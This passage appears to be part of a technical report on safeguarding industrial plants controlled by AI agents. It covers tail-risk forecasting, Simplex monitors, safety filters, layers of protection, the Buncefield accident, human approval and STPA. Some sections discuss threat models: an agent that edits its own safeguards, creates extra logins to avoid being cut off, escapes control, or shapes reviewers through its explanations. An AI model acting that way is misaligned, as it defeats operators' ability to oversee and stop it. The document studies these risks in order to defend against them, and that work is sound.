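A trial that counts only failures learns little from each success. Recent methods also measure how close each case came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each test question would produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually refused. They found that the probability for the worst question, *p*, tends to grow with the number of questions, *n*, in a regular way:

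−log *p* = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

The constants *C* and *k* come from fitting a line to the ten riskiest questions. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

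When the researchers forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. A plant could use such forecasts to judge whether a danger is remote or likely, but they are too rough to separate neighbouring safety integrity levels (SILs). The tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions and assumed that later questions resemble earlier ones. The result also depends on only ten data points, so it is sensitive to which questions are in the sample.

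Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a cheaper way to measure the risk of a single question. They altered a model's internal calculations to make harmful answers common, then corrected for the alteration:

risk ≈ average of *h*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)

*x* is an answer from the altered model, and *h* is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the original and altered models give that answer. If the original model gives a particular harmful answer one time in 10,000 and the altered model gives it one time in two, each occurrence counts as 0.0002 of a failure. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate risks of about one in 10,000. Overall, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition.

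Such an estimate applies only to the wording tested. In the same study, rewording one harmful question, with no attempt to trick the model, raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. For an agent, a different phrase in a maintenance log might have a similar effect. The method requires access to the model's internals and a reliable judge of harm, and the study tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering. Two papers from September 2026 have similar limits. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also estimates the risk for a fixed prompt, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that estimates vary substantially with the prompts a tester expects.

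OpenAI's forecasts used real conversations, so they depended less on guesses about what users would ask. Most were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. But for GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. They did beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. If the failure depends on an ability the new model has just gained, such as access to a valve, replaying old conversations may never trigger it.

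## Limits enforced outside the agent

Since no practical test can rule out a rare, dangerous failure, engineers also need to limit what such a failure could do. They can place software between the agent and the plant to block or correct harmful commands, and add separate devices that act if a harmful command gets through. These limits work regardless of why the agent chose a command, but they depend on sensors, valves and a description of the plant, any of which can be faulty.

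### Permissions and fixed action lists

The simplest limit is to withhold access. An agent that tunes a column's heating can have its own login, with permission to read 200 instruments and change one setpoint. The plant's server should refuse every other command, because the agent may not follow an instruction to leave other equipment alone. Engineers can also restrict the setpoint to a range, such as 80°C to 90°C, and limit changes to 0.5°C every ten minutes. The agent then needs more than three hours to cross the range, which gives operators time to notice the change.

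A fixed action list is stricter, because the agent can only choose from actions that engineers have listed. Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) used one to defend networks of small connected devices in *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*. Language-model agents proposed combinations of ten defensive measures, such as dividing up the network. Ordinary deterministic software made the final choice, rejected combinations that conflicted and put the rest in a checked order. In tests of 500 and 1,000 decisions, the system never activated conflicting measures together.

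That result follows from the design, since the software refuses any combination that its table marks as a conflict. It does not show that the table is right, but ten measures have only 1,024 combinations, so engineers could check every one. A harder problem is that whether an action is safe can depend on the state of the plant, so the limit must depend on it too. For example, opening a tank's inlet valve is harmless when the tank is a third full but dangerous when it is nearly overflowing.

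### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance provides such a limit. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on a running system. Suppose an agent controls the inlet valve of a tank that overflows above 10 m. Simplex works as follows:

1. The agent, which is the untrusted controller, sends a command for the valve.
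2. A monitor, small enough for engineers to test thoroughly, reads the tank's level.
3. A switching rule compares the level with a boundary that engineers worked out in advance. Below the boundary, the agent's command goes through.
4. At the boundary, the switch disconnects the agent and gives the valve to a trusted backup controller, which closes it.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent an overflow, so the boundary must be lower than 10 m. Suppose the level can rise by at most 0.3 m a minute, and the valve closes slowly, reducing this rate by 0.1 m a minute at the start of each minute. After the backup takes over, the level can rise another 0.2 m in the first minute and 0.1 m in the second. The monitor checks once a minute, so the level can also rise 0.3 m between checks. The total is 0.6 m, so the boundary should be 9.4 m. If engineers set it at 9.9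 m instead, a tank at 9.8 m could pass one check and be overflowing by the next.

With the boundary at 9.4 m, the tank cannot overflow whatever the agent commands, provided the figures are right and the gauge, monitor, switch, backup and valve all work.

They also need a rule for giving control back. If the agent regained control of the valve at 9.39 m, the level might return to the boundary within a minute, and the two controllers could alternate all night. Returning control only after the level is below 8 m and someone has found the cause would prevent this.

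### Reachability and shields

Simple addition was enough to find the tank's boundary. For more complicated equipment, engineers can use reachability analysis, which calculates the states a system can get into. They start with the set *S* of acceptable states and repeatedly remove any state from which the plant might be forced out:

*W*₀ = *S*

*W*ₖ₊₁ = all *x* in *W*ₖ for which some action *a* keeps *f*(*x*, *a*, *d*) in *W*ₖ for every disturbance *d*

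When a round removes no states, the right actions can keep the plant safe indefinitely from any state that remains. A tank at 9.8 m that is filling by 0.3 m a minute has not overflowed, but the calculation removes this state because the level would reach 10.1 m even if the valve were closed at once.

A shield uses this result to list the permitted actions for each state. The agent can choose among them, and if it proposes anything else, the shield substitutes a permitted action. Reinforcement learning researchers developed shields partly to keep agents from doing damage during training.

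The main difficulty is state explosion, as in model checking. Six variables with 100 possible values each have a trillion combinations. For larger plants, engineers can approximate the safe region. A cautious approximation excludes some safe states, which may reduce production.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the list of states with a formula, *h*, that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the tank, *h* can be the distance to the limit:

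*h* = 10 − level

Suppose now that the valve responds immediately, so software can set the rise in each one-minute step. A safety filter could require the next *h* to be at least 0.9 times the present *h*, so the tank uses up at most a tenth of its remaining space in one step. At a level of 8 m, *h* is 2 m, so the next *h* must be at least 1.8 m. If the agent proposes a rise of 0.3 m, the filter cuts it to 0.2 m. At 9.5 m, the filter allows a rise of at most 0.05 m.

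After *n* steps, the remaining space is at least:

*h*ₙ ≥ 0.9ⁿ × *h*₀

This is always positive if *h*₀ is, so the level can approach 10 m but never reach it.

In general, the filter looks for the command *u* closest to the agent's proposal that satisfies the rule:

minimize (*u* − *u*agent)² subject to *h*next ≥ (1 − *γ*) × *h*

The tank uses *γ* = 0.1. With *γ* = 0.5, the agent could raise the level from 8 m to 9 m in one step, so it would fill the tank sooner but leave less time to deal with anything unexpected. Unlike Simplex, which replaces the agent at the boundary, the filter leaves most commands unchanged and changes the others as little as possible. It can also limit several variables together. For the cooled reactor described earlier, *h* could measure the distance to the combined limit on feed and coolant temperature.

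Language models are too slow to run such a filter or the fastest control loops. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) therefore recommend that the model adjust targets every few seconds or minutes while a conventional controller keeps the process stable. Safety filters check each target before it takes effect. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps the previous target. They treat a wrong answer from the model as a disturbance of limited size, so engineers can use existing mathematics to calculate how far the process might stray.

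They present this as a design template, not a theorem, and identify the lack of stability proofs as the field's main open problem. Nothing inside a language model guarantees that its errors will be small, but an external filter can limit them. If the filter keeps a temperature target between 80°C and 90°C, the target can be wrong by at most 10°C, provided the right value is also in that range.

### When the gauge is wrong

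The proof for the tank applies to the level reading that the filter receives. Suppose the gauge reads 0.5 m low. When it shows 8 m, the real level is 8.5 m, and the filter still allows a rise of 0.2 m. If the agent keeps filling as fast as the filter permits, the gauge shows 9.54 m 14 steps later. The real level is then 10.04 m, and the tank is overflowing even though the filter has applied its rule correctly at every step.

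If engineers know that the gauge never reads more than 0.5 m too low, they can set the filter's limit at 9.5 m. A stuck gauge is worse because its error grows as the tank fills. If the display froze at 8 m, the filter would keep letting the agent raise the level by 0.2 m every minute, and the tank would be full after ten minutes.

A separate switch near the top of the tank could solve this, though a better filter would not. As part of a safety instrumented system, the switch would close its own valve on the inlet pipe. It would only need to detect whether liquid had reached it, so it would not depend on the exact level or on what the agent intended.

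### Counting layers of protection

Engineers use layer of protection analysis to estimate how often an accident will happen despite the safeguards. They take the frequency of an event that would cause the accident if nothing intervened, then multiply it by the probability that each layer of protection fails. A safeguard counts as a layer only if it can prevent the accident by itself and does not depend on that event or on the other layers.

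A reference table from AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives a failure probability of 0.1 for an ordinary control system and 0.01 for a relief valve. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, says in a podcast that the rules for the process industries let engineers claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from the ordinary control system. A safety filter running on that system would be subject to the same limit, however good its mathematics. Kenexis also warns that a standby controller does not count as redundancy. If both controllers run the same faulty program, both will produce the same error.

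Suppose an agent's commands would overfill the tank once a year if nothing stopped them. A filter fails to stop one in ten of these, operators miss one in ten alarms, and a separate high-level switch fails once in 100 times. The expected rate is:

1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 overflows a year, or one in 10,000 years

This multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently.

### Buncefield

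A tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, overflowed on 11 December 2005 despite several safeguards against overfilling. *Buncefield*, a report by the Competent Authority (the British regulators responsible for major hazards), explains why none of them worked.

Petrol had been flowing since the previous evening into Tank 912, which held 6 million litres. At 3:05 a.m. the tank's gauge stuck, so the control-room display showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. The display had three alarms, for successively higher levels, but all three used the stuck gauge, so none sounded. Staff usually relied on the alarms to tell them when to act.

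A separate switch higher in the tank should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. It had a lever for testing, which needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The manufacturer had not made this clear, and the installers apparently thought the padlock was only meant to deter tampering. They did not fit the padlock, so the switch could not work.

Petrol began to spill from the roof vents at 5:37 a.m., two and a half hours after the gauge stuck, and formed a vapour cloud about 360 m across. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firewater pump, and the cloud exploded almost at once, probably because of a spark from the pump. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people, though nobody died, and the fire lasted five days. Courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and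 costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

There had been plenty of warning that the gauge was unreliable. DNV GL (2016), a safety and certification company, counted 14 tank-gauging faults in three months. Howard (2013) recounts in *The Buncefield Incident* that the gauge would be working each time the repair engineer left, but would then stick again.

### Shared sensors and editable safeguards

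The three alarms at Buncefield were one layer of protection, because a single fault disabled them all. The imaginary tank's filter and operators' alarm are also one layer if they share a gauge. A safeguard that the agent has permission to edit is not a separate layer either, because the faulty reasoning that leads the agent to overfill the tank might also lead it to disable the safeguard.

| Arrangement | Expected overflows |
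|---|---|
| Filter, alarm and switch all separate | One in 10,000 years |
| Filter and alarm fail together because they share a gauge | One in 1,000 years |
| Shared gauge, and the agent can edit the switch's logic | One in 10 years |
| The agent can edit all three | One a year |

Even the second row is too optimistic if a faulty gauge causes the overfilling. If the agent keeps filling because the gauge is stuck, a filter or an alarm that uses the same gauge will not help. If this happened ten times a year and nobody noticed, a switch that failed once in 100 times would allow an overflow about every ten years.

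An agent could still help at a depot like Buncefield by comparing the flow into each tank with the rise on its gauge every minute, and reporting any level that stayed constant while petrol was coming in. It would need good flow data, and the Competent Authority found that control-room staff lacked easy access to enough information about incoming fuel. The comparison would be an extra check, and the high-level switch would still have to work without it.

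### Google's cooling system

Google's data centres are an early example of several limits working together. In 2016 the company began using an AI system that recommended ways to save cooling energy. Operators found the recommendations useful but laborious to carry out, so Google let the system control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it worked.

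Every five minutes, Google's data-centre AI took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. It discarded those it had low confidence in, then checked the best of the others against safety limits set by the operators. The data centre's own control system checked the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could end AI control at any time and return to the ordinary rules. Google also kept the AI within a narrower range of conditions than the equipment could handle, giving up some savings.

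The improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. As at Yokkaichi, the controller surprised the people who knew the equipment best, here by making colder water than usual in winter to save energy.

Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind later tried a similar method at two sites with less steady demand, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of 9% and 13% in three-month trials at the two sites. The AI and the conventional controller ran on alternate days, which gives better evidence than a comparison with past performance.

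Their controller had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. The researchers could guarantee the first kind, because software can reject a forbidden setpoint before sending it. They could not guarantee the second kind, because a future water temperature also depends on the weather, the building and the equipment. Instead, several neural networks predicted each reading, and the controller discarded any action for which:

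average prediction + *α* × spread of the predictions > limit

Suppose the networks predict an average of 7.0°C with a spread of 0.4°C, and *α* is 2. The cautious estimate is 7.8°C, so a limit of 7.5°C would rule the action out. This works only if the networks disagree when they are likely to be wrong. During development, the networks' predictions often did not depend on the proposed actions at all, because the conventional controller's records varied too little for the networks to learn what a change would do. The team had to write tests to detect this. Sensors also drifted, and deposits gradually made the chillers less efficient.

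The AI and the conventional controller both sometimes broke the limits on readings, about equally often. Occasional breaches may be acceptable for an office's temperature but not for a reactor's pressure. Sometimes the limits on actions conflicted and left no permitted action, so the researchers had to work out with building managers which limits were necessary.

The method has since become a commercial product. Jim Gao, who helped develop Google's system, now leads Phaidra, which sells AI control for data-centre cooling. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that reported savings are not always comparable and may not reliably indicate what another site could save.

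### Proofs and predictions before each action

Newer methods let a language-model agent choose its actions freely, then check them. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the agent must express each action in formal logic. A program called a solver then checks whether the action contradicts a set of safety rules. For example, if a tank's level is 9.5 m and the rules limit it to 10 m, the system blocks an action that would raise it by 0.6 m.

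In tests on bank transfers and attempts to smuggle data out of a company, the method stopped every forbidden action and no legitimate ones. The core calculation averaged 0.44 milliseconds. The guarantee covers any agent, even a hostile one more intelligent than people, but it assumes that the agent cannot bypass the check or alter the rules, and that the formal description of an action matches what the action will do. A bank's computer stores an account's exact balance, whereas a plant has to measure its levels. If a gauge reads 0.5 m low and shows 9.5 m, the solver can correctly prove from that reading that a rise of 0.3 m is safe, and the tank will still overflow.

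ProbGuard, the monitor that learns from records of past runs, gives an estimate rather than a proof. Wang and colleagues also tested stricter settings than those described earlier, which gave up to 38.66 seconds' warning in driving, but the result of no false alarms applied only to a looser setting. In household tasks, stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.6%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than when the monitor only prompted it to reconsider.

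A monitor of this kind has to allow for events missing from its records. If a state led to the same next state 100 times out of 100, a simple count would give every other outcome a probability of zero. ProbGuard adds a small number to the count of each physically possible outcome. If two outcomes are possible, adding 1 to each count gives the unseen one a probability of 1/102. This is a reasonable precaution, but the figure comes from the added number rather than from evidence about the plant.

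### Checking a plan on a digital twin

A digital twin lets an agent try a whole plan before any machinery moves. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Stuttgart, Xia (2026) puts the twin between the agent and the machinery. The twin gives the agent a description of the plant's current state and a set of functions it can call, then turns those calls into operations. Prototypes carried out a high proportion of their tasks correctly. Xia acknowledges that the approach depends on precise digital models and still needs people in safety-critical conditions.

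A successful trial on a twin shows only that the plan worked in the simulation. A twin updated with live data copies the errors of faulty sensors. If the tank's gauge reads 0.5 m low, the twin starts every trial with 0.5 m of space that does not exist. Engineers could run each plan on several versions of the twin, including one with a gauge that reads low and one with a leaking valve, and reject the plan if any version overflowed. This would protect against the faults they simulated, but it would also reject some safe plans.

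### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the most ambitious attempt to base this kind of checking on mathematics. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. It hoped to offer numerical safety guarantees like those in nuclear power and aviation.

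The programme has since changed direction. In the revised plan of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann attributes this to faster AI progress than expected and the fading prospect of an international agreement on gatekeepers. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialized models to building open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity the first application. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems, though first-round projects will run to completion. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed both active and closed projects, with funding still open for cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

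Control of physical systems remains a later aim. Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller whose combined behaviour has been certified, which is essentially the Simplex architecture. The possible applications listed include industrial process control and water treatment.

The tools could help most with finding certificates, which are mathematical objects that prove a system safe. The tank's *h* is a simple example. Finding a suitable *h* for a plant with 50 interacting variables may be beyond a human engineer, but checking a proposed one is much easier. An AI could therefore search for *h* while a small, trusted program checks each candidate. That would make proofs easier to produce, but engineers would still have to show that the model describes the real plant.

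### Weak valves and false trips

A filter can also fail because the equipment can't keep the system within the filter's limits. Suppose the tank's inlet valve leaks even when shut, raising the level by 0.02 m a minute. At 9.8 m, the filter allows exactly that rise. Above 9.8 m, it allows less than the leak adds, so no valve command satisfies the rule, and the tank is full ten minutes after passing that level. A drain that could remove more than 0.02 m a minute would solve the problem, but only if the filter could open it.

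Engineers therefore have to show that a safe command will always exist, even with the equipment in its worst expected condition. Once the reactor's cooling valve is fully open, for example, no filter can get more cooling from it.

Making a monitor more sensitive produces more false trips. If it checks the plant once a minute and wrongly detects danger in one check out of 100,000, it will shut the plant down about five times a year. If a real danger arises once in ten years, about 98% of the shutdowns will be false. Each shutdown interrupts production, and restarting a plant has its own hazards. Staff may start to ignore or bypass the monitor.

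A common remedy is to install three sensors and act when at least two signal danger. If each has a 1% chance of giving a false signal, and their faults are independent, the chance that at least two do so is about 0.03%. The same arithmetic applies to missing a real danger. But three identical sensors may all clog with the same deposits, so the true chances of error are probably higher.

### When "off" is not safe

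Closing the inlet makes the tank safe, but many systems cannot be made safe just by stopping them. A nuclear reactor still produces about 6% of its full heat just after shutdown and needs cooling long afterwards. Cutting all power to the cooled reactor described earlier would stop its coolant pump and could cause the runaway that the shutdown was meant to prevent. The right response is to stop the feed and keep the coolant flowing. At Buncefield, starting the firewater pump, a standard emergency action, probably set off the explosion.

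Hospitals and electricity grids have to keep working even when an agent is overridden. If an agent controls the power supply to an intensive care unit, the backup controller must maintain the supply. If an agent is drawing 500 MW from a group of batteries to support a grid, disconnecting the batteries removes 500 MW at once, and other power stations may not be able to replace it in time. A backup controller could instead hold the output steady, then reduce it by 10 MW a minute, giving the grid's operators 50 minutes to find other sources. This would work only while the batteries had enough charge, so the monitor would have to switch to the backup before they ran low.

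For such systems, engineers have to design a reduced form of service and prove that the backup can sustain it long enough. The safe state may also change with conditions. Shutting down a heating network might be harmless in June and dangerous in January. A backup that always does the same thing is easier to verify but may not be right for every season.

### Stopping the agent and making the plant safe

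Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. If staff disconnect it while the tank is at 8 m and filling by 0.2 m a minute, the valve stays open and the tank is full ten minutes later. Control code that the agent wrote will also keep running.

Cutting off an agent can be difficult too. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and legally stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. Someone would first have to find the computers running the system. Backup power might then keep them running, as it did at data centres in two recent grid connection failures.

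The paper presents cutting power as the last of six steps, after monitoring, revoking logins or network access, shutting down the model, shutting down the data centre and forcing network companies to disconnect it. The earlier steps can also fail. For example, revoking an agent's known logins does not help if it has created others.

Colgan and colleagues write about systems that have escaped their owners' control. A plant's owner is much better placed to stop its own agent, because it controls the equipment that receives the commands. It can block the agent at the plant's network boundary without finding the agent's computers or waiting for a court. This works only if every route to the equipment passes through that boundary. An agent with a second connection, perhaps through a maintenance contractor's modem, could still send commands.

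The backup controller should take over as soon as the agent is blocked, so that the process is never without control. Staff can then compare the setpoints, alarm limits and control code with the last approved versions, and restore any that the agent changed. They need to keep the approved versions where the agent cannot edit them. They also need to make the changes in a safe order, since suddenly returning a hot reactor to its old settings could cause a new disturbance. Staff can rehearse this by disconnecting the agent during a quiet period, with operators ready to step in, and checking that the process settles.

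## Human approval, hazard analysis and rules on autonomy

The ability to disconnect an agent is useful only if someone decides to do it in time. Companies usually leave that decision to operators, who can be involved in three ways. With approval before each action, the agent proposes a change and waits for an operator to accept it. Under supervision with a veto, the agent acts by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. In manual fallback, operators run the process themselves after the agent fails or someone switches it off.

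### How much time operators have

These arrangements differ in what happens if the operator does nothing.

| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | When it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The plant keeps its present settings | The agent makes many proposals, or an urgent correction has to wait |
| Supervision with a veto | The agent's change takes effect | A fault develops faster than anyone can notice and stop it |
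| Manual fallback | Only the conventional controls are running | Operators are out of practice or do not know what state the process is in |

An agent that proposes a change every five minutes needs 288 approvals a day. If the operator on shift takes three minutes to check each proposal, checking takes up three minutes of every five, and a second agent working at the same rate would create more work than one person can do. Ten-second checks would take only 48 minutes a day, but ten seconds is too short to compare a proposal with the trends in feed, coolant and temperature. Dangerous proposals may also be rare. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the operator sees one about every 35 days.

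A veto works only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is unavoidable

If the imaginary cooled reactor loses all cooling and an alarm sounds at 355 K, the operator has about two minutes to find the cause and restore cooling before the temperature passes 360 K, after which it is too late. The slower runaway that follows two small setpoint changes leaves almost two hours, but the operator may not notice anything wrong until most of that time has passed.

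Requiring approval can cause harm by delaying a correction. If the agent detects the loss of cooling and proposes to cut the feed, waiting for approval could use up the two minutes. Engineers can avoid this by letting the agent make a few protective changes without approval, once they have checked that those changes are safe in every condition where the agent might make them.

### Bainbridge's ironies

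The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. One of these is taking over when the automation fails, which takes more skill than routine work because something unusual is happening. Yet the automation has removed the routine work that kept operators in practice. The first operators of an automated plant can rely on what they learned by running it manually, but later operators don't have that experience.

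Monitoring is difficult too. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour if little happens. If a company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable, as the staff at Yokkaichi had to. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

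Bainbridge wrote about conventional automation and argued mainly from what psychologists knew about skill and attention. Later experiments measured some of the effects. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When it recommended the wrong action, users followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it. Psychologists call this over-reliance on the aid automation bias.

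If plant operators did as badly, requiring their approval would stop only about a third of an agent's dangerous proposals. Trained staff probably do better. *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed studies, mostly of decision aids for clinicians. In its pooled results, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

The evidence on lost skills is more mixed. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely flew it manually. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. If plant operators are similar, they may remember how to move a valve but be slow to work out which one to move.

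Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% a few months afterwards. This was an observational study, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. Few such measurements exist for control rooms. CISA lists skill erosion among the risks of AI in OT but gives no figures.

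### Fewer approvals and more practice

A plant can reduce the number of approvals by requiring them only for steps that are hard to reverse, such as venting gas or bypassing an interlock. If 2% of the agent's 288 daily changes are hard to reverse, operators have about six a day to judge and can spend 20 minutes on each.

It is hard to decide which steps need human approval. A 5% increase in the reactor's feed is easy to undo for almost two hours and impossible to undo after that. A series of small, reversible changes can also lead to a state from which the plant cannot recover. Engineers therefore have to define the steps that need approval by their effect on the plant's present state, not just by the type of command. A safety filter could do some of this by sending an operator any change that would leave less than a certain safety margin.

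Managers can also measure how carefully operators check. Airport security services project fake images of weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them. A plant could similarly insert deliberately wrong proposals into the approval queue and use software to prevent them from taking effect. If operators reject only 60 out of 100 of these, engineers should not assume in their risk calculations that human approval stops 90% of bad proposals. Operators may also stay more alert if they see bad proposals more often.

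Operators can keep their skills by practising running the plant without AI. Doing this one day a month would forgo about 3% of the agent's savings. They can also use simulators to practise for emergencies that would be too dangerous to stage. CISA recommends teaching staff to check an AI's output against other sources, including separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses. For example, an operator may be able to hear that a pump has stopped even if the agent reports that it is running.

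Rehearsal also requires enough people. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a commentary for the research organization RAND, warns that training and career paths could collapse if employers assume that permanent automation is close, which might leave society without enough people for essential work. This is an opinion, and Price does not measure how likely it is. The concern applies to manual fallback because a plant that used to need five operators on a shift cannot return to manual control with two, however well trained they are.

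### System-theoretic process analysis

Even when operators have more time and practice, engineers still need to know which situations to prepare for. They can identify these with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues. STPA treats safety as a control problem, so it can find dangers that arise when every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. Engineers can apply its steps to an agent that changes the feed setpoint of the cooled reactor.

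The analysts first list the unacceptable *losses*, such as injury or a ruptured vessel. They then list the *hazards*, which are system states that lead to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. One hazard is that the reaction produces more heat than the cooling can remove. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint. Here, the cooling must always be able to remove more heat than the reaction produces.

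Next they draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what. Managers set a production target, operators supervise the agent, the agent sends setpoints to a PLC, and the PLC moves the valves. Information about the reactor should flow back up through the same levels. If another agent manages the chilled water, the diagram shows that both agents affect the same reactor and that neither receives information about the other's changes.

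For every command in the diagram, the analysts then look for *unsafe control actions*, using four standard questions. For the agent's control of the feed, the answers might be:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when needed | The agent fails to cut the feed when the cooling weakens |
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The agent raises the feed while the coolant is getting warmer |
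| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent raises the feed before the extra coolant is flowing |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent restores the feed before the reactor has cooled |

Finally, they look for the causes of each unsafe action. The agent might raise the feed while the coolant is getting warmer because its temperature reading is ten minutes old. It might have an accurate reading but assume that the cooling system is clean. Or it might have no information about what the chilled-water agent will do next. Each cause suggests a different remedy, such as rejecting old readings, reporting the remaining cooling capacity or making both agents obey one combined limit. The analysts also consider safe commands that have no effect, for instance because a valve is stuck.

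They ask the same questions about human operators. An operator's command to disconnect the agent is unsafe if it comes after the point of no return, or if it leaves the feed at the agent's last high setting.

STPA does not calculate how likely an accident is, and two teams may draw different diagrams and find different hazards. It also works better when an agent's actions are narrowly limited. Analysts can go through the four questions for each setpoint if the agent can change only three. But if it can edit control logic, the single command "change the program" has a practically unlimited number of effects, so analysts have to rely on checks of the resulting code.

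### What a study of coding agents found

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to AI agents that write code inside an AI company. They modelled a typical company from public documents and assumed it already had monitoring, human review and restricted environments for its agents. The control structure had a safety team, a software engineer and the coding agent, all acting directly or indirectly on the company's code.

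One unsafe control action found in the hazard analysis is a stop command that reaches the agent after it has already done harm. The safety team might recognize the danger but lose time in the company's approval procedure, or the warning might wait in a queue before reaching them. No component has to fail for this to happen. In the documents the model is based on, the companies that gave a figure reviewed suspicious cases about 30 minutes after the agent had finished. A setpoint agent could make six more changes in that time, and a reactor without cooling would have run away long before the review.

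A second method, which looks at how ordinary work varies, led to the finding that an agent's explanation shapes what a reviewer expects to see in its code. Reviewers usually read the two together, and Carlucci and colleagues point out that the explanation can affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. A control room could reduce the effect by showing operators the proposed setpoint and the relevant readings first, and the agent's reasons only after they have formed a view.

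The same method showed how safeguards might weaken together. Staff could remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, let exceptions to permissions accumulate and leave the number of reviewers unchanged while the agent's output grows. Each decision might be reasonable on its own, but all of them reduce the safety margin. Replacing the model can immediately create a gap, because staff adjusted the monitoring to the old model.

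A third method was to examine the companies' published rules. The rules named an authority that could expand an agent's use before a full audit, but none responsible for restricting it. A plant can easily check its own procedures for the same omission.

Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of these problems occur in practice, which would require companies' internal records. They also used language models to suggest possible causes, which may have influenced their findings. The study is therefore better evidence that STPA can produce useful questions about agents than evidence that any particular company is at risk.

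### Official guidance for OT and IT

In joint guidance on AI in operational technology, published in December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies state that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and that language models can produce plausible but false information.

The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of concerns about safety and delays. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. If an AI is updating control logic, they recommend adding points where a person must intervene, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a separate sensor disagrees. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and the owner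 should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before that happens.

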